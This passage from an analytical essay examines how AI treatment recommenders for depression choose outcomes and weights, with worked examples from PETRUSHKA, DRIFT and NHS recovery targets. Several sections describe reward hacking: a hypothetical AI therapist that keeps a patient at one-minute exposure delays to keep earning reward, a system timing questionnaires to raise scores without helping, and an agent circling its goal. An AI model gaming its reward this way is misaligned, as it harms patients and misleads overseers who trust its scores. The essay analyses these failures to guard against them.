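The main outcome in PETRUSHKA's trial was staying on treatment. Tomlinson, Furukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Personalise antidepressant treatment for unipolar depression*, argue that this measure combines patients' and clinicians' judgements of how well a drug works and how tolerable it is. Staying on treatment also matters in itself, since most antidepressant prescriptions run for less than 30 days, which is too short to find out whether the drug helps. But people continue or stop for other reasons too. One patient may keep taking tablets that do little because stopping makes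 her dizzy, and another may stop because he feels well. The teacher could still be taking her antidepressant at week eight and still be at home. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Choosing the right antidepressant for people with unipolar depression* (2022), lists depressive symptoms, quality of life and functioning only as secondary outcomes.

A developer who chose functioning as the training objective would first have to find evidence of it in patient records. Turner and colleagues asked 34 clinical staff at a Dutch university hospital what treatment should achieve. Their answers covered symptoms, general well-being, social functioning and the patient's own goals. The hospital rarely recorded these numerically, so the researchers built software to extract them from clinical notes. It looks for sentences that pair one of these themes with a word for change, and scores "participation improved"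 as +1 and "more anxiety" as −1.

The software classified 95% to 99% of test sentences correctly, but accuracy can be high when most sentences are irrelevant. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed sentences and false alarms, ranged from 0.38 to 0.86 depending on the theme. The software also skips sentences that report no change, so a note that the teacher is "still off work" would add nothing to her score, even though it may be the most important fact in her file.

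The objective must also specify when to measure each outcome. PETRUSHKA predicts results at eight weeks, when nausea may have passed but weight gain may have only just begun. Tomlinson and colleagues had planned to use routine records for longer-term results, especially side effects. Ostinelli and colleagues later found that the primary-care records of side effects were inaccurate and incomplete, so they relied on trials. A later measurement would suit the teacher's goal of returning to work, but by then more patients would have dropped out of the data, and more events unrelated to the drug would have occurred in their lives.

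A weighted sum is the most flexible choice because it can include all of these outcomes. It also requires developers to state how much of one outcome they would trade for a given amount of another.

### Rewards for a sequence of treatments

When a system learns a sequence of decisions, the final result depends on several treatments. Q-learning, a common method, works backwards from the end. For two decisions, Laber and colleagues define:

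Q2(h2, a2) = E[Y | H2 = h2, A2 = a2]

Q1(h1, a1) = E[max over a2 of Q2(H2, a2) | H1 = h1, A1 = a1]

The history h1 is what the clinician knows at the first decision, and h2 is what she knows at the second, which can include the first treatment and its result. Q2 is the expected final outcome for each possible second treatment. Q1 is the expected final outcome for each possible first treatment, assuming the patient then gets the best second treatment.

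Let Y be 1 if the teacher reaches remission at either step of treatment and 0 if she doesn't. Drug A gives her a 40% chance at the first step, and if it fails, the next treatment has a 20% chance. Her overall chance is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.52. If she starts on Drug B, her chance is 35% at each step, so her overall chance is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.58. Q-learning therefore starts her on Drug B.

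A reward based only on the final result ignores how the patient feels during treatment. Suppose her PHQ-9 score starts at 16, and her scores at weeks 6, 12, 18 and 24 are 4, 4, 4 and 4 under one plan and 16, 16, 16 and 4 under another. Both plans earn the same reward because both end in remission, though the second involves at least three more months of depression. Rewarding the fall in score at each visit doesn't solve this, because the falls add up to 12 points under both plans. To count the months of suffering, the developer has to penalise the score itself at each visit. The penalties then total 16 and 52, so the faster plan earns the higher reward. Developers can also discount later rewards, which favours early improvement but gives less weight to relapse and side effects that develop slowly.

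In *Precision medicine for depression*, Mulsant, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a tool for one such later decision, whether to continue or change treatment after four weeks. They analysed 1,307 American veterans who had not yet responded, and used response at week 12 as Y. The chance of response ranged from 11% in the least promising group to 40% in the most promising. The tool identified 77% of patients as candidates for a change. Week-12 response leaves out the withdrawal symptoms or new side effects that switching might cause, so a tool built on it could recommend switching too readily. A low chance of response also doesn't mean that another drug would work better.

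### One patient, two drugs and a change of weights

Suppose a model predicts the teacher's gains on two drugs, on scales where 0 means no improvement and 1 means full recovery. Drug A gains 0.60 on symptoms and 0.30 on functioning. Drug B gains 0.50 and 0.45. If symptoms have weight w and functioning has the remaining 1 − w, the totals are:

Drug A: 0.60w + 0.30(1 − w) = 0.30 + 0.30w

Drug B: 0.50w + 0.45(1 − w) = 0.45 + 0.05w

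Drug A wins when 0.25w is greater than 0.15, which means that w must be above 0.6.

| Weight on symptoms | Drug A | Drug B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.475 | B |
| 0.6 | 0.480 | 0.480 | Tie |
| 0.7 | 0.510 | 0.485 | A |
| 1.0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | A |

The predictions are the same in every row, so making them more accurate could not show which row is right. A system trained only on a symptom score uses the last row, even if its developers did not see this as a decision about functioning.

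The effect of a weight also depends on the units of the outcome. Suppose another developer reasons that few patients recover fully in eight weeks, and rescales functioning so that half of a full recovery counts as 1. The functioning gains double to 0.60 and 0.90. With a weight of 0.7 on symptoms, drug A now totals 0.60 and drug B 0.62, so the recommendation switches to drug B even though the drugs and the stated weights are the same. For the same reason, a developer can't call equal weights neutral without first justifying the scales.

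A maximin rule avoids weights by comparing each drug's lowest gain across the outcomes and picking the drug whose lowest gain is highest. Drug A's lowest gain is 0.30 and drug B's is 0.45, so the rule picks B. This suits someone who fears that treatment will improve her scores but not her life. But the rule can sacrifice a large gain on one outcome for a tiny gain on the other. It would pick a drug that gains 0.46 on both outcomes over one that gains 0.90 on symptoms and 0.45 on functioning. The choice also depends on the units. With the rescaled functioning figures, the lowest gains are 0.60 for A and 0.50 for B, so the rule picks A instead.

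### Methods for several outcomes

Statisticians have tried to avoid choosing the weight of each scale by hand. In *Representation Learning for Integrating Multi-domain Outcomes to Optimize Individualized Treatments* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2020), a neural network learned how to combine several scales. The method assumes that a few hidden mental states produce the answers on all of them. The network infers these states before and after treatment, and a decision rule picks the treatment with the best predicted states.

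The researchers tested it on 808 STAR*D patients whom citalopram had not helped, using it to choose between SSRIs (citalopram's drug class) and other treatments. The data included the 17 HAM-D items, a second symptom scale and the Work and Social Adjustment Scale (WSAS), which measures functioning. The new rule gave a lower average HAM-D score (12.23) than five methods that minimised a simple sum of the scores, but it did not do best on functioning. Its average WSAS score, where lower is also better, was 20.27, and three of the other methods did slightly better, the best scoring 19.98. The gaps on both scales were small.

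The method didn't remove the need for weights either, because Chen and colleagues had to combine four hidden states into one total. They scored each state as healthy or unhealthy based on how it related to the questionnaire items, most of which came from the HAM-D. Functioning was one of the 19 measures in the model.

Lu, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Learning of Individualized Treatment Effect on Multi-Domain Outcomes*, apply the idea of protecting the worst case. Their method, DRIFT, also infers hidden factors from individual symptoms. It then takes a clinician's overall rating of improvement as an anchor, and considers every weighting of the factors that stays reasonably close to that rating. The method solves:

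τ* = argmax over τ of [min over φ in Φ(δ) of R_φ(τ)]

Here τ is a formula that predicts each patient's benefit from treatment, and φ is one possible weighting of the factors. Φ(δ) is the set of permitted weightings, and a larger δ includes weightings further from the anchor. R_φ(τ) measures how well τ predicts benefit under weighting φ. The inner minimum finds the weighting under which τ predicts worst, and the outer maximum finds the τ that predicts best in that worst case. DRIFT therefore maximises worst-case prediction quality across weightings, which is different from maximising a patient's lowest gain. Lu and colleagues prove that the resulting rule also maximises the worst-case average benefit, but only under extra assumptions, including normally distributed patient features.

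The researchers trained DRIFT on 168 patients from EMBARC, a trial of sertraline against placebo, and tested how often it correctly predicted the direction of sertraline's effect on outcomes absent from the training data. For the two items DRIFT predicted worst, both related to mania, it was right 34% and 36% of the time, compared with 7% and 11% for a model trained only on the overall rating. For side effects, DRIFT was right 31% to 32% of the time, and the simpler model 0% to 12%.

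Lu and colleagues conclude that DRIFT prevents recommendations that relieve depression but trigger mania. These results fall well short of showing that, since the accuracy is far below the roughly 50% expected from a coin toss. Accuracy this low probably reflects a real conflict. The patients whose mood benefits from sertraline may also get side effects from it, so no single prediction of "benefit" can have the right sign for both.

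Laber and colleagues deal with such conflicts by letting the rule return more than one treatment. For each outcome, clinicians state the smallest difference that would make them change a patient's treatment if all else were equal. The rule recommends a single treatment if that treatment is better by at least that much on one outcome and not worse by that much on the other. Otherwise, the rule returns both.

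For the teacher, drug A is 0.10 better on symptoms and drug B is 0.15 better on functioning. If the smallest difference that matters is 0.05 on both scales, the outcomes favor different drugs and the rule returns both. If that threshold is 0.12 for symptoms and 0.10 for functioning, only B's advantage counts and the rule returns B. If it is 0.20 for both, the drugs are too similar to separate and the rule again returns both. With two decisions in a row, the rule keeps a first treatment if at least one acceptable second step would make it worthwhile.

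These thresholds are easier to obtain than weights because clinicians can consider one outcome at a time. In simulations, Laber and colleagues compared the method with rules that used fixed weights. When few patients faced conflicting effects, fixed weights worked well unless they were badly wrong. When 45% or 80% of patients faced them, weights only slightly different from a patient's own could do nearly as badly as always picking the worst treatment in the returned set. The set-valued rule was more stable, but this result assumes that clinicians pick the better treatment from the set three times out of four. The method also gives less help where choices are hardest. In the simulation where 80% of patients faced conflicting effects, only 10% had a single best treatment, so the rule left the choice to clinicians for everyone else.

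### How PETRUSHKA ranks drugs

PETRUSHKA uses a weighted sum, and the patient controls part of it. The calculation has four steps.

1. The software makes its predictions for symptoms, stopping and 30 side effects. For side effects with enough data, the baseline is the patient's own estimated risk on paroxetine. For the rest, it comes from pooled trial results.
2. It converts each prediction into a value on a common scale, so that it can add points on the HAM-D to percentages.
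3. It asks the patient which side effects she most wants to avoid, if she wishes to answer, and divides the side-effect weight accordingly.
4. It adds everything up and ranks the drugs by their totals.

If r₁, r₂ and so on are the patient's shares for each side effect, and they sum to 1, the total is:

value = ⅓ × symptoms + ⅓ × staying on the drug + ⅓ × (r₁ × side effect 1 + r₂ × side effect 2 + …)

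Here is an invented case with two drugs, C and D, and two side effects. All values run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| | Drug C | Drug D |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Staying on the drug | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding weight gain | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Avoiding nausea | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| **Total if weight gain gets ¾ of the side-effect weight** | **0.58** | **0.68** |
| **Total if nausea gets ¾ of the side-effect weight** | **0.66** | **0.62** |

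The teacher, who fears weight gain, would see drug D first, while someone with the same predictions who dreads nausea would see drug C first. So the teacher's answers can change the ranking but not the thirds. She has no way to tell the software that she would accept any side effect to get back to her classroom, or that she would rather stay a little depressed than gain weight.

*Extending the Impact of Mood Disorder Care Through Treatment Optimization and Accessibility*, an editorial, describes the patient's choices as "deal-breaker" side effects. In a weighted sum, however, a drug with a high risk of weight gain can still come first if it does well enough on everything else. A drug is ruled out only if the clinician excludes it beforehand. Ostinelli and colleagues also acknowledge that the list of side effects omits emotional blunting, which matters to many patients and might even count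 as improvement on a symptom score if the patient cries less.

The developers treat the three parts of the sum as independent, but patients often stop taking a drug because of its side effects or because it isn't working. Side effects and symptoms therefore count twice, once directly and once through stopping, which makes it hard to tell from the one-third weights how much influence each has. The trial found that the tool succeeded on the primary outcome, staying on the drug, but this is partly because the tool was built to maximise it. Ostinelli and colleagues describe the equal weights as a choice for the tool's first version, and later versions could let patients adjust them.

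### Who should set the weights

*Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency* (Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of a prototype with 22 physicians. Each physician chose an antidepressant for each of three fictional patients, before and after using the prototype. One version showed only the predicted chances of remission and side effects, another ranked the drugs with weights fixed by three senior psychiatrists, and the third let physicians set the weights with sliders.

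For Emma, a fictional patient, the prototype estimated a 46% chance of remission and a 25% risk of sexual problems on sertraline, against 39% and 5% on bupropion. If a percentage point of each outcome counts equally before weighting, sertraline scores higher only when remission gets more than 74% of the weight. Emma is very worried about sexual side effects, so she might well give remission less weight than that.

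Physicians rated the sliders 4.2 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.4 for the expert weights and 3.3 for the bare predictions. One participant objected that weighing outcomes was "precisely the clinical work that psychiatrists should be doing", while a primary care physician liked the expert weights because they "felt like magic". Physicians changed their initial choice in 6 of 18 decisions (33%) with the sliders, 5 of 19 (26%) with the bare predictions and 3 of 19 (16%) with the expert weights, so the differences amount to only a few decisions.

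A changed choice is also not necessarily better. The predictions were invented, and no patient took part. Kleinerman and colleagues accept that real preferences may not fit a weighted sum. For example, a patient might not mind gaining two kilos but refuse to gain ten.

Fixed weights save time, treat similar patients alike, and let a trial test one version of the tool instead of a separate version for each user. But the people who set them may not share the patient's priorities. The Dutch clinicians who told Kan, Jörg and colleagues that a return to work was not a necessary goal might reasonably give symptoms a weight of 0.8, and the tool would then recommend drug A to a teacher whose main goal is to get her job back. Laber and colleagues point out that a trade-off that is right for patients on average need not be right for any particular patient.

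The patient has the best claim to decide how much weight to give the outcomes that mainly affect her own life, though her preferences may shift as her depression lifts. A clinician can deal with serious risks before any weighing starts, for example by ruling out a drug that is dangerous for her heart, so that a good score on sleep can't compensate for the danger.

The teacher also doesn't need to give an exact number, which few people could do with confidence. The choice between drugs A and B depends only on whether symptoms should get more or less than 60% of the weight. Her clinician could describe the two likely results, either somewhat better mood and sleep or a better chance of teaching again by summer, and ask which she would rather have.

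## How optimising a symptom score can harm patients

Careful weighting can't fix a recommender if its scores stop tracking suffering and functioning, which may happen once people choose treatments to improve the scores. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, in the context of monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts that Keith Hoskin reworded the remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it.

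*Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's list of four mechanisms. The psychiatric cases here are illustrations.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Psychiatric case |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score is real benefit plus noise, so the top scorer is partly lucky | A drug leads its rivals after a few small trials |
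| Causal | Something moves the score without moving the target | A sedating drug improves the sleep items and leaves mood alone |
| Extremal | The score tracks the target in its usual range but not at the extremes | Higher doses remove a patient's last traces of sadness along with her capacity for joy |
| Adversarial | People who know that the score matters manipulate it | A clinic has patients repeat a questionnaire until the result looks good |

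### Noise

Suppose one treatment looks 4 HAM-D points better than another. Half of the variation in such differences reflects real benefit and half is chance. The best estimate of the real difference is then about 2 points:

expected real difference = average difference + 0.5 × (observed difference − average difference) = 0 + 0.5 × (4 − 0) = 2

This assumes that the average difference across such comparisons is zero, that the errors are unrelated to real benefit, and that both follow a bell curve. If the first treatment in each pair were 1 point better on average, the estimate would be 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5.

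The exaggeration grows with the number of options. Suppose the real benefits of ten drugs have a standard deviation of 2 points, and so do the errors in estimating them. On average, the top-ranked drug will appear about 4.4 points better than a typical one but will actually be about 2.2 points better. With a hundred options, the figures are about 7 and 3.5. Choosing the top-ranked drug therefore still helps on average, and the harm comes from overstating its benefit. The teacher might accept some weight gain for a 4-point advantage but not for a 2-point one.

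*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest mechanism to counter, because developers can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to shrink each estimate. Shrinking can also change how drugs rank. If a drug looks 5 points better in small trials, where only 30% of the variation is real, its expected advantage is 1.5 points, less than the 2 points above.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on how often the measure and the goal are very far apart. If large gaps are common enough, pushing the measure higher becomes useless for the goal, or even harmful. In psychiatry, a large gap would occur when a treatment's symptom score badly misstates what the treatment does for patients. A system that searches for the best score is more likely to choose such a treatment than a random choice would be.

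### Sleep, appetite and mood in one total

Sedation can produce such a gap. The HAM-D's three insomnia items are worth up to 6 points, so consider two hypothetical drugs.

| Average fall in score | Sedating drug | Other drug |
|---|---|---|
| Three sleep items | 3 | 0.5 |
| The other 14 items | 4 | 5.5 |
| **Total** | **7** | **6** |

A recommender trained on the total picks the sedating drug, though the other drug does more for everything except sleep.

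*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same causal mechanism in language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because they are more informative, but a system that learns to favour length can write longer answers that are no better. Similarly, people who recover from depression usually sleep better, but a drug can improve sleep without bringing about the rest of the recovery.

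Mirtazapine, a sedating antidepressant that also increases appetite, is the closest real example. It ranked second for efficacy among the 21 drugs that Cipriani and colleagues compared, though not clearly ahead of the SSRIs. Hieronymus, Lisinski and Eriksson (2024), in *Impact of sedative and appetite-increasing properties on the apparent antidepressant efficacy*, analysed individual records of 5,974 patients from 37 company-sponsored trials. After six weeks, HAM-D totals had fallen further on mirtazapine than on SSRIs, but depressed mood had improved more on SSRIs. SSRIs were also slightly ahead on a subscale of six core items (mood, guilt, work and activities, slowness, anxiety and general bodily symptoms), though that difference could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded the sleep, appetite and weight items from the total, they found no significant difference between the drugs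 at any visit.

The results also depended on when they were measured. After one week, patients on mirtazapine were doing better on the work and activities item than patients on SSRIs. By week six they were no longer ahead, and patients on venlafaxine, another antidepressant, had improved more on that item than patients on mirtazapine. A system that learned from early scores could therefore mislead someone whose main goal is to get back to work.

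Sedating drugs can still treat depression. Amitriptyline improved sleep, as expected of a sedating drug, but it also improved depressed mood more than mirtazapine did. Trazodone's largest gains are on the insomnia items, but *Role of trazodone in treatment of major depressive disorder* cites an analysis in which its antidepressant effect was independent of them. *Treatment effect and safety of seltorexant as monotherapy* reports a small trial of an experimental drug in which scores on the HAM-D depression scale fell by 7.0 points on the 20 mg dose and 4.4 on placebo. The drug kept its advantage after the researchers removed the sleep items, though the 40 mg dose did not clearly beat placebo. Developers could rerun their rankings without the sleep items to learn which drugs' positions depend on them.

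For many patients, better sleep is itself a relief. The teacher lies awake nearly every night, and Hieronymus and colleagues accept that mirtazapine may suit people who mainly complain of poor sleep and appetite. If her doctor prescribes it to help her sleep, they both know that is the aim, but if a recommender ranks it first on a total score, she may think it is better for depression in general. *Pharmacological modulation of hyperarousal in insomnia associated with major depressive disorder*, a review from September 2026, warns that a drug may lengthen sleep but cause drowsiness and slow thinking the next day, which would be a problem in a classroom.

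The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale (HAM-D) has an item for weight loss but none for weight gain. If a patient fears gaining weight, a drug that increases her appetite can therefore improve her score through the effect she fears.

Side effects can also make a drug look less effective than it is. *Do side effects of antidepressants impact efficacy estimates* (Hieronymus, Lisinski and colleagues, 2021) pooled 13 trials of duloxetine, some of which included SSRIs. Among patients who completed treatment on an active drug, those with more severe side effects had higher HAM-D totals but not higher scores on the six core items. The remission rate was 44% among patients with none of the side effects studied and 34% among those with the most severe. Patients may have reported some symptoms of depression as side effects, but the complaints were more common on the drugs than on placebo, so the drugs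 probably caused many of them.

The MADRS has the same bias to a lesser degree, according to *Is the total score of the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale affected* (Østergaard, 2023). Giving side effects their own weight, as PETRUSHKA does, doesn't remove this bias. If a drug causes insomnia, the same sleepless night can count against it twice, as a symptom and as a side effect.

### Harms that a good score can hide

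Emotional blunting, a dulling of both pleasant and unpleasant feelings, is the clearest case of a low symptom score that may not mean recovery. *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment* (De las Cuevas, 2026) estimates that about 40% to over 60% of people on antidepressants experience it. Most of the figures come from surveys, which may attract people with complaints. Patients who meet the usual criteria for remission also report blunting. In *Prevalence of emotional blunting and its association with childhood adverse experiences* (August 2026), the intensity of blunting in remitted patients did not correlate with the severity of their depressive symptoms.

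The cause of emotional blunting is often unclear. *Emotional Blunting in Hong Kong Patients with Major Depressive Disorder* cites a study in which about 56% of patients attributed their blunting to depression, while 45% thought their antidepressant was affecting their emotions. Over a third had stopped taking the drug or were considering stopping. Other patients welcome blunting as a rest from overwhelming anxiety, at least for a while.

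De las Cuevas warns that clinicians who mistake emotional blunting for leftover depression may raise the dose. Software could repeat that mistake at every visit. A patient who feels nothing might score 0 for low mood and 3 for lack of interest or pleasure on the PHQ-9. A rule that used only the total score, and raised the dose until it reached 4 or less, could not detect that the drug was the problem.

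Depression scales record sexual side effects poorly. The PHQ-9 doesn't ask about sex, and the HAM-D's item on it is worth at most 2 points. In the duloxetine trials, 7.0% of patients on active drugs had a sexual side effect at the end of treatment, compared with 2.5% on placebo. The true rates are probably higher. Moncrieff, Hobday and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal* that trials that set out to test efficacy tend to miss side effects, especially subjective ones.

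In *The effects of antidepressants on cardiometabolic and other physiological parameters*, Pillinger, Arumuham and colleagues pooled data on 58,534 people and 30 antidepressants, from studies with a median length of eight weeks. Average weight change differed by about 4 kg between agomelatine and maprotiline, and some drugs differed greatly in their effects on heart rate and blood pressure. They found no association between changes in depressive symptoms and metabolic disturbance, so a falling depression score isn't evidence that a drug is metabolically safe for the patient.

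Withdrawal begins when a patient stops the drug, often long after the recommender's training score was recorded. Researchers disagree about how common it is. A review by Jonathan Henssler and colleagues found that 31% of people had at least one symptom after stopping an antidepressant, or about 15% after subtracting the rate among people who had stopped a placebo. The review put the rate of severe withdrawal at 3%. Moncrieff and colleagues reanalysed only the five studies that had assessed withdrawal systematically and got 55%, with an uncertainty range of 31% to 81%.

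The reanalysis covered 601 people and did not subtract a placebo rate. Baethge, Bschor and Henssler (2025), in *Double counting, double standards*, replied that it left out 97% of the patients in the original review and all the placebo results. This is a fair criticism of the 55% estimate, but a large sample doesn't help much if the researchers in most of the studies never asked the right questions. Neither estimate is very informative about long-term use, because the people in Henssler's studies had taken antidepressants for an average of less than six months, whereas half of British users have taken them for more than a year. Rennwald and Hengartner (2025), in *Post-acute withdrawal syndrome (PAWS) after stopping antidepressants*, found that evidence on withdrawal lasting six weeks or more is sparse.

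An eight-week score also can't record a relapse in month nine. Longer follow-up would help, but withdrawal and relapse can look alike in the data. In *Do withdrawal symptoms predict depression relapse after antidepressant cessation?*, 50% of patients who stopped their drug had four or more withdrawal symptoms, compared with 21% of a control group, and their depression scores also rose. A model trained on records that label withdrawal as relapse could overestimate the risk of stopping and recommend that patients stay on a drug they no longer need.

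### Patients who leave before the last score

Patients who drop out may be those who did worst. Suppose 100 patients start each of two drugs. On the first, 60 stay to the end and 36 of them reach remission. On the second, 90 stay and 45 reach remission. A model trained only on complete records would calculate remission rates of 60% and 50% and recommend the first drug. Of everyone who started, at least 36% reached remission on the first drug and at least 45% on the second.

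The duloxetine trials show a milder version of this problem. Only 76% of patients had a final rating. Among those patients, 41% of the people on active drugs were in remission, but the rate was 35% when the researchers included people who had left early and used their last available score. That method is also biased, since some people who left might have improved later.

Routine services lose even more data. Before England introduced NHS Talking Therapies (formerly Improving Access to Psychological Therapies, or IAPT), services had outcome data on fewer than 40% of their patients and probably overestimated their results, according to *Update on the Improving Access to Psychological Therapies programme in England*. Patients in the programme now fill in questionnaires at every session, so it has outcomes for 97% of those who finish treatment.

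Patients count as having finished treatment if they attend at least two sessions. *The 2018 UK NHS Digital annual report* explains that 60% of people referred in 2017–18 did not get that far, mostly because they missed the first appointment or stopped after one session. *Recovery, completion and further referral after Improving Access to Psychological Therapies*, a study of services in Norfolk and Waveney, suggests counting recoveries among everyone who starts treatment, which would give services a reason to pay attention to people who leave.

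### Recovery targets in England

Staff in this programme also work under targets. According to NHS Providers, which represents health service organisations, the 2026/27 targets are for 51% of patients to reach reliable recovery, up from 48%, and for 69% to improve reliably. Since April 2018, the programme's payment rules have tied part of each service's income to results, including questionnaire scores.

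The choice of target affects which patients a service has an incentive to accept. Wheeler, Orbell and Rakow (2023), in *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy Service*, applied different definitions of success to the records of 7,064 patients at one service. Recovery meant finishing treatment with a PHQ-9 score below 10 and a score below 8 on the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety scale. Reliable change meant a fall of at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 and 5 on the GAD-7.

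| PHQ-9 score at the start | Recovered | Changed reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (5–9) | 61.5% | 21.1% |
| Moderate (10–14) | 48.6% | 34.4% |
| Moderately severe (15–19) | 35.3% | 41.1% |
| Severe (20–27) | 22.9% | 40.6% |

A manager who needs a high recovery rate has a reason to take mild cases, while one who needs a high rate of reliable change has a reason to take more severe ones. On the PHQ-9, a fall from 10 to 9 can count as a recovery but a fall from 27 to 10 can't, because the final score must be below 10. The newer target of reliable recovery also requires a large enough fall. This rules out the fall from 10 to 9, but severely ill patients still have the furthest to go. The records date from 2009 to 2012, before the payment rules, so they show what the incentive would be but not how managers respond to it.

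Staff accounts suggest that some managers respond to recovery targets by favouring clients who are likely to recover. BACP's *slaves to the machine*, an article from a British professional body for counsellors, describes interviews with 15 practitioners, who spoke of services "cherrypicking" such clients. Another counsellor, who worked mainly with refugees and asylum seekers, said managers had ended that work because those clients' results were lowering the service's recovery rate. The manager of an inner-city service wanted reliable improvement to be the main target, since it gives credit for a patient's progress.

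The psychotherapist and researcher Elizabeth Cotton surveyed 650 of the programme's workers in 2019, and 41% said they had been asked to manipulate data (British Sociological Association, 2021). Managers had encouraged therapists to coach patients towards positive answers, to repeat questionnaires until the answers were positive, and to fill in forms for patients who had left. Claire Murdoch, then the health service's mental health director, responded that patients give their views outside sessions, without the therapist present (Dalton, 2021, *NHS mental health therapists pressurised to exaggerate success rates, expert claims*).

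Some workers who were asked to manipulate data may not have done it, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer the survey, but 41% is still too high to dismiss. Anyone who trains a recommender on such records should check whether a therapy's good results come from services with unusual patterns, such as many final scores just below the cut-off. Software that decides whom to accept could also reproduce the cherry-picking, even if nobody is dishonest. If it is trained to maximise the recovery rate, it can do so effectively by turning away severely ill patients.

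### Means rewarded as ends

Some proxies are steps towards recovery, and a system rewarded for reaching a step may never go further. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the hypothetical example of an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. People with the disorder may wash their hands or check locks repeatedly. In exposure therapy, a therapist brings up a thought that triggers the urge to do so and asks the patient to hold off, at first for perhaps a minute and later for longer.

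Suppose the system learns its goal from people's choices between transcripts of real therapy sessions. People may prefer a transcript in which the patient delays acting on an urge for a minute, because the delay is a step towards a cure. A common learning method would treat that delay as valuable in itself. Since a cured patient leaves and the system gets no more reward from treating her, it can collect more reward by asking for one-minute delays indefinitely than by building up to the longer delays that would cure her.

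The mathematical version has three states. A system waits in a common state that earns 0, passes through an intermediate state that earns −1, reaches a goal that earns a large reward, say 20, and returns to the start. If the system has a 1-in-50 chance of leaving the common state at each step, a full round takes 52 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.37 per step. Now suppose the system learns the wrong reward for the intermediate state, +1 instead of −1. A full round would then appear to earn 21, or about 0.40 per step, while staying in the intermediate state would appear to earn 1 per step. The system therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

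Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means and ends has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. The theorem covers only their simple example. In practice, a company would probably notice and fix a therapist that never got past one minute, but the system might then settle on some other intermediate step.

PETRUSHKA can't get stuck in this way, because it ranks drugs for one decision and doesn't learn from a stream of rewards, but a system that manages treatment over months could. Suppose such a system gets one point for each point a patient's PHQ-9 score falls and loses nothing when the score rises. It would get 16 points for a patient who goes from 16 to 8, back to 16 and down to 8 again, but only 12 for a patient who goes from 16 to 4 and stays well. Subtracting points for rises fixes this particular fault, since the system would then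 get only 8 points for the first patient. Marklund and colleagues mention a simulated cyclist that was rewarded in a similar way for moving closer to its goal and learned to ride in circles around it.

### Predictions that come true

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts by changing the treatment a patient gets. Suppose 40% of patients recover with 12 sessions of therapy and 20% recover with four, whether or not they have jobs. A service has been giving 12 sessions to patients with jobs and four to those without. A model trained on its records will predict a 40% chance of recovery for patients with jobs and a 20% chance for those without. If the service then gives 12 sessions only to patients with the higher predicted chance, next year's results will match the predictions. The model will look accurate, and retraining it on the new records won't change its predictions.

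Real records contain differences in recovery rates that a model could reinforce in this way. In the data that Wheeler and colleagues analysed, 46% of people in work recovered, compared with 29% of those with long-term sickness. Illness probably explains some of the difference, but poorer care or fewer sessions could too. A teacher who has been off work for months could get a shorter course of treatment because a model trained on such data predicts a poor recovery.

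This can happen without software. The counsellor who worked with refugees told BACP that managers treated a client's return for more therapy as evidence that the first course had failed, and so as a reason not to offer another. Clients who might have recovered with a second course therefore didn't get one.

Switching drugs early raises the same difficulty. If clinicians changed treatment for every patient flagged at week four by Mulsant and colleagues' tool, nobody would find out how many would have responded to the original drug by week 12. Acting on a prediction can also make it look wrong. A patient who is predicted to get worse may receive extra care that keeps her well, and the warning will then look like a false alarm. To distinguish a good prediction from one that came true only because clinicians acted on it, researchers need some patients whose treatment did not depend on the prediction,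 ideally because it was assigned at random.

### What automation adds

Doctors use the same proxies. They read the trials that ranked mirtazapine highly, and they may keep a patient on a drug because her PHQ-9 score fell while she was becoming emotionally numb. If the staff accounts are right, the English recovery targets distorted care without any AI. A recommender that uses an imperfect score could still do better than the prescribing it replaces, so relying on the HAM-D is not by itself a good enough reason to reject one.

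Automation makes some errors more widespread. Suppose 1,000 doctors each treat 100 depressed patients a year. If some doctors overrate sedating drugs and others underrate them, researchers can compare how patients do on different treatments. If all the doctors follow one tool that overrates sedating drugs, the same error reaches 100,000 patients, and it is harder to detect because fewer patients take the alternatives. But a consistent error is easier to trace than the separate habits of 1,000 doctors, and developers can correct it for everyone with one update, provided that someone measures more than the score the tool was built to improve.

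Software can also consider more options than a doctor can. A doctor might choose among four or five familiar drugs, while a tool for picking one antidepressant might compare 20 or 30. With a list that short, the likely harm is limited to choices such as mirtazapine for someone who would have done better on an SSRI. A system that also sets doses, times follow-up questionnaires and writes its own messages to patients has far more options, including many that no clinician would think to try. It might find that patients report fewer symptoms when the questionnaire arrives on a Saturday morning. Sending it then would improve the score of the teacher, whose mood drops on Sunday evenings before the school week, without making her feel any better.

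## What the models learn from, and how well they predict treatment effects

Once developers have chosen an outcome, they have to estimate how a patient would do on each treatment. They can never check those estimates directly for one person, because she takes only one treatment at a time. Trying the alternative afterwards doesn't solve this, because her situation will have changed. If the teacher switches to bupropion after eight weeks on sertraline, she has been ill for longer, one treatment has already failed, and the school holidays may have started.

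### Prognosis and treatment effect

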